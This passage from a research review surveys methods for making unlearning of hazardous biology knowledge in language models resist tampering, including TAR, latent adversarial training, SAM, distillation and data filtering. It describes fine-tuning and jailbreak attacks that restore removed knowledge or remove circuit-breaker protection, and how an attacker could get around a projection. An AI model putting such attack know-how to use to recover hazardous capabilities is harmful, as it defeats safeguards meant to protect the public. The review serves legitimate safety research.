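Averaging over attacks also makes a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker needs only one that works. The biology average would be about 35% if 22 attacks left the model at 29% and the other four restored it to 70%. Tamirisa and colleagues did find that TAR was less reliable when the attacker trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights, or used some learning rates that the simulated attackers hadn't. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite two later evaluations in which TAR resisted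 fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing noticeably less fluent. They left TAR out of their own experiments for these reasons and because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate to run.

TAR's retain loss penalises changes to the model's representations of retain texts, but unlike CIR, TAR doesn't filter shared directions out of the update. If training still damages representations that harmless text uses, we would expect the large loss of general accuracy, though accuracy alone can't show which representations changed. TAR may work more by moving the model to a point where the kinds of fine-tuning rehearsed in training make little progress than by removing knowledge. That would explain why unfamiliar attacks do better.

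Tamirisa and colleagues also applied TAR to refusals, where it helped less. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, 72.5% against the ordinary Llama model, and 84.8% against a version with circuit breakers. So in this test, fine-tuning removed the protection that circuit breakers give against jailbreak prompts.

### Masking conflicting updates

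MUDMAN, which Sondej and colleagues developed before the projection methods, also trains an attacking copy. In each round, it trains the copy a little further on the forget set, computes an unlearning gradient on the copy, and applies that gradient to the main model only where its sign matches the sign of a running average of the retain gradients. This mask lets about half the weights change, and a small step on those should also lower the loss on retain text.

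Sondej and colleagues have a hypothesis for why a copy helps. Once ordinary unlearning has switched off the part of the model that produces "Paris", the gradient no longer reaches that part, so unlearning stops even though the fact is still there. Fine-tuning the copy switches that part back on, and unlearning can continue. The hypothesis fits their observation that unlearning gradients shrink late in a run. Rescaling the gradients to a fixed length helped a good deal. In a 14-million-weight model that had unlearned Python, the loss on Python code after relearning was 8.5 with rescaling and 4.8 without it.

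Sondej and colleagues report a 40% improvement over TAR, most of it from the mask. They compared their method with a simplified TAR that lacked the initial unlearning step, so the full version might have done better. In the biology experiment, they discarded any run that lowered the model's score on MMLU (without its biology and health questions) by more than one percentage point, a limit that TAR's losses would have far exceeded. But the largest model had only about a billion weights, and the attacker fine-tuned on the same kind of text that the model had unlearned. They acknowledge that they would need Deeb and Roger's split of the facts to tell whether the knowledge was removed or only hidden.

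In the ablations, selective updates mattered more than rehearsing attacks. Removing the mask made the results much worse, while removing the simulated attacker made a clear difference on biology but none on texts about cruelty to animals. This agrees with the shared-representation account, in which robustness depends on what an update leaves unchanged. This line of work led to CIR.

### Attacking the activations

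Simulating an attack on the weights takes many training steps per round. Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses a cheaper attacker who changes the model's activations instead. For each forget text, the software searches for a small vector $\delta$ which, added to the residual stream, makes the model predict that text well:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\left(g(f(x) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}\right)$$

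Here $f$ is the part of the model before the chosen layer, $g$ is the part after it, $\tilde{y}$ is the unwanted text, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the push. The software then trains the weights to keep unlearning despite the push. If an ordinary unlearning step has only hidden "Paris", a small push may reveal it, and training can then target it.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, added latent adversarial training (LAT) to gradient ascent and to RMU on Zephyr-7B. They then tried to recover the removed knowledge by training 20 times on only two examples from the forget set, and took the best score from three checkpoints along the way. On average, this attack raised WMDP accuracy by 15.7 percentage points. When unlearning included LAT, the attack closed 59.9% of the accuracy gap to the original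 model, compared with 74.7% when it did not.

Two passages can't contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so most of that rise must have come from knowledge already in the weights, or from restoring a general ability to answer. Either way, unlearning had probably changed something that many answers depend on.

LAT's advantage is also less certain than the percentages suggest. In biology, RMU finished at 50.3% without LAT and 43.0% with it, but the standard errors were 5.8 and 7.4 points from only three runs, so the difference could easily be noise. In cybersecurity, the attack raised RMU from 28.4% to 35.0% and RMU with LAT from 24.4% to 31.0%. Both rose by 6.6 points, so LAT had made the model forget more at the start but had not made the forgetting harder to reverse. LAT lowered general test scores only slightly, by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 on AGIEval, a test built from exam questions.

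Latent adversarial training (LAT) is meant to make forgetting withstand a perturbation in any direction at one point in the network. The resulting weight update can still include whatever France and Spain have in common, so a developer could in principle combine LAT with a projection method. None of these experiments tested that combination.

### Flattening the loss surface

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) rehearses an even shorter attack. Before each update, it asks how bad the unlearning loss $L$ could become if something moved the weights $w$ by a distance of up to $\rho$, and it minimises that worst case:

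$$\min_w \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} L(w + \delta)$$

In practice, SAM approximates the worst case with a single small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Suppose one setting of the weights has an unlearning loss of 0.1, which rises to 2 after such a step, and another has a loss of 0.3, which rises only to 0.4. Ordinary training would favor the first setting, but SAM favors the second, which a little fine-tuning would do less to undo.

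The first tests of SAM in unlearning found consistent gains, but Xiao and colleagues reported that the gains in their 2026 rerun were inconsistent and often came with a loss of general performance. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues tested SAM against attacks on small models that had unlearned either Korean or multiplication and division. SAM became considerably less robust as the attack grew from 40 steps to 500.

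That pattern makes sense because SAM accounts only for small changes to the model's weights, and an attacker who trains for hundreds of steps can move the weights out of the flat region. SAM also flattens the loss surface without choosing which representations to change, so the edit may still lie along directions that ordinary training on biology would restore.

### Several inhibitors, or a projection that stays

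If unlearning only adds an inhibitor, as Qian and colleagues suggest, a single inhibitor covering every hazardous fact is easy to disable. Their method, layered unlearning, tries to build several. The developer splits the forget set into groups and unlearns them in stages, training the model at each stage to retain the groups not yet unlearned.

With three groups of capitals, the model would first unlearn the European ones while keeping the Asian and African ones. It would then unlearn the European and Asian ones while keeping the African ones, and finally unlearn all three groups. The protection depends on which capitals the attacker can train on. Training on African capitals should disable only the inhibitor from the last stage, so the first two would still suppress Paris. Training on European capitals other than Paris may disable all three inhibitors, since all three cover Europe, and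 that would bring back the Asian and African capitals as well.

O'Brien and colleagues cite this work among the evidence that several hundred or fewer steps of fine-tuning can undo existing safeguards. If the shared-representation account is right, layering could help to the extent that the stages change different representations. The procedure doesn't ensure that they do, since facts about European and African capitals both rely on the meaning of "capital".

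CIR projects directions out of the update, and the model then runs normally. Metamorphosis Representation Projection, a method from 2025, instead projects an unwanted direction $\mathbf{v}$ out of the model's hidden states at chosen layers whenever the model processes text. No calculation can reverse this projection. If $\mathbf{v}$ is $(0, 1)$, the hidden states $(3, 4)$ and $(3, 9)$ both become $(3, 0)$, so later layers can't recover the original.

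An attacker with the weights can get around the projection without reversing it. If the projection is a separate component, the attacker can delete it. If the developer has merged it into the neighbouring weights, the attacker can train earlier layers to carry the same information along another direction, because those layers still store the facts. The shared-representation account also predicts that every harmless text that uses $\mathbf{v}$ will lose that part of its representation, so this approach needs a direction that almost nothing else uses.

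### Copying the behaviour into new weights

All the methods described so far edit weights that once held the knowledge. Lee and colleagues asked whether any amount of training on outputs could make such weights safe. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They call the second model an oracle because it shows what perfect unlearning of Korean would look like.

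They then trained the bilingual model to give the same next-token probabilities as the oracle, until the two were almost indistinguishable on both languages. As a comparison, they trained a randomly initialised model to copy the oracle in the same way. They then fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle, while the randomly initialised copy learned it about as slowly as the oracle.

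Two models with nearly identical outputs differed sharply under attack, which is some of the clearest evidence that a model's answers can't show whether knowledge is gone. The oracle also provides a baseline that relearning tests otherwise lack, which is how quickly a model should learn facts that are truly missing.

In practice there is no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. They unlearned Korean in one experiment and multiplication and division in another. They then distilled each unlearned model by training a fresh network to reproduce its predictions. The fresh networks resisted relearning far better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

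The shared-representation account explains this well. The fresh network must learn what "capital" means to copy the teacher's predictions about Madrid. But if the teacher never predicts "Paris" after "The capital of France is", nothing trains the link between France and Paris. An attacker can still strengthen the network's representation of "capital", but the network has no stored link between France and Paris for this to recover.

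A student is less robust when its teacher retains some of the knowledge. On arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with RMU still had 6.8% accuracy on the problems it was meant to forget, compared with 1.3% for a teacher trained to be maximally uncertain about them, and the RMU teacher's student was less robust. The same weakness could arise when unlearning works in only one language. If the teacher still completes the sentence about France correctly in Russian, the student can learn the fact from that completion.

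Distilling into an empty network costs nearly as much as the original training, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO). It damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

$\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the unlearned weights, $N$ is random noise, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the amount of damage. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 0.5 with a noise value of 0.2 becomes 0.212. Distillation then repairs the model. More damage makes the unlearning more robust but the repair longer. Even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably for Korean, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

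At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute. It needed labels for only about 0.01% of the training text, because the student learns from the teacher's predictions rather than the documents themselves.

The results on WMDP are less impressive. With Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, UNDO made the unlearning of both biology and cybersecurity more robust to seven kinds of attack, but it lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance of robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model too briefly, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as its original training used. A large developer could pay for more distillation. Many developers already distil large models into smaller ones to save running costs, and unlearning beforehand would add little to the expense.

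### Filtering hazardous text before training

Apart from the filter's mistakes, a model trained on filtered text directly meets the strict standard for unlearning, so it is the natural baseline for testing whether knowledge is absent. If an unlearned model regains the knowledge faster than a filtered model learns it, some of that knowledge was probably still in the unlearned model's weights.

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter first searches documents for terms that a language model had listed from WMDP's biology papers. Over 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to be suspect and are kept without further checks. A small classifier can then read the rest and decide which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the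 computing used for training.

Lee and colleagues had called precise filtering at this scale impractical. *Deep Ignorance* avoids the problem by filtering less precisely. The stricter of its two filters skips the classifier and removes every document with at least two listed terms, which amounts to 8.42% of the main training set. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities on standard tests. However, they left virology out of their test of harmless biology because it overlaps so much with WMDP, so their results don't show how much introductory virology the models lost.

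O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected. The attack ran for about 10,000 steps and took 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. The filtered models resisted throughout. O'Brien and colleagues reported that they were more than ten times as resistant as models treated with the best methods applied after training, which in their comparison were circuit breakers with and without LAT. Unlike Deeb and Roger's attack, this one trains directly on the hazardous subject, so it tests both whether any of the knowledge is left and how hard it is to teach.

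Fine-tuning on WikiText is a milder attack that gives more direct evidence about shared representations. It left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly removed the protection from circuit breakers. Encyclopaedia articles are an unlikely source of specialised facts about pathogens, so the circuit-breaker models must have held most of those facts all along, and training on ordinary text was enough to undo whatever had been hiding them.

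Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, far above chance, so a score in the 40s on the full benchmark need not reflect any knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also tested the models without showing the options together. The filtered models scored at chance on this test, while on multiple choice, circuit breakers did slightly better than filtering before any attack.

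Ten thousand steps is not a high barrier in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, since finding and assembling hazardous documents takes expertise. Their models were also weak by current standards, and training stopped soon after they reached 50% on WMDP biology. A more capable model might infer more of the missing facts from related ones.

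Adding altered documents that stated false biology did not strengthen the filter. It often raised the models' scores, perhaps because the documents made the models better at guessing.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing facts than tendencies. Two other groups removed toxic and harmful text from training and found that the models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn a tendency such as toxicity without precise information, whereas a specialised fact appears in only a few documents. CIR has a similar limitation because it protects whatever is common to the whole forget set.

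### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtering training data keeps a model from learning certain facts, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in the prompt. For example, a model that never learned the capital of France can name it if the prompt contains an article about Paris. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

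Circuit breakers helped here because they disrupt the processing of biological text regardless of its source. A filtered model with circuit breakers resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract, and it withstood worked examples better than a model with filtering alone. But every combination failed when an attacker first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

The same gap should affect any truly selective unlearning method. If an update removes only the link between France and Paris, the model can still use that link when someone states it in the prompt. A method that prevents this has to damage the model's ability to understand text about the whole subject, which would also worsen the summary a student gets after pasting in a virology textbook.

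How serious this is depends on what the attacker can find. Someone who can find the hazardous document with a search engine can read it without a model, so the model adds less, though it may still help to explain the document or combine it with others. The gap can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without dual-use knowledge and giving only trusted users access to a database that supplies it.

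### What developers report doing

By August 2025, several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers they cite gave precise details of what it filtered, how, how much, or how it evaluated the result. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a developer's filter resembles the one in *Deep Ignorance* or catches only the most obvious material.

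Benchmark scores give a rough check of whether filtering kept knowledge out of a model. The four open models in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* scored far higher on WMDP biology than they could have by always choosing the longest option. Whatever their developers filtered, these models still had most of the knowledge that the benchmark tests.
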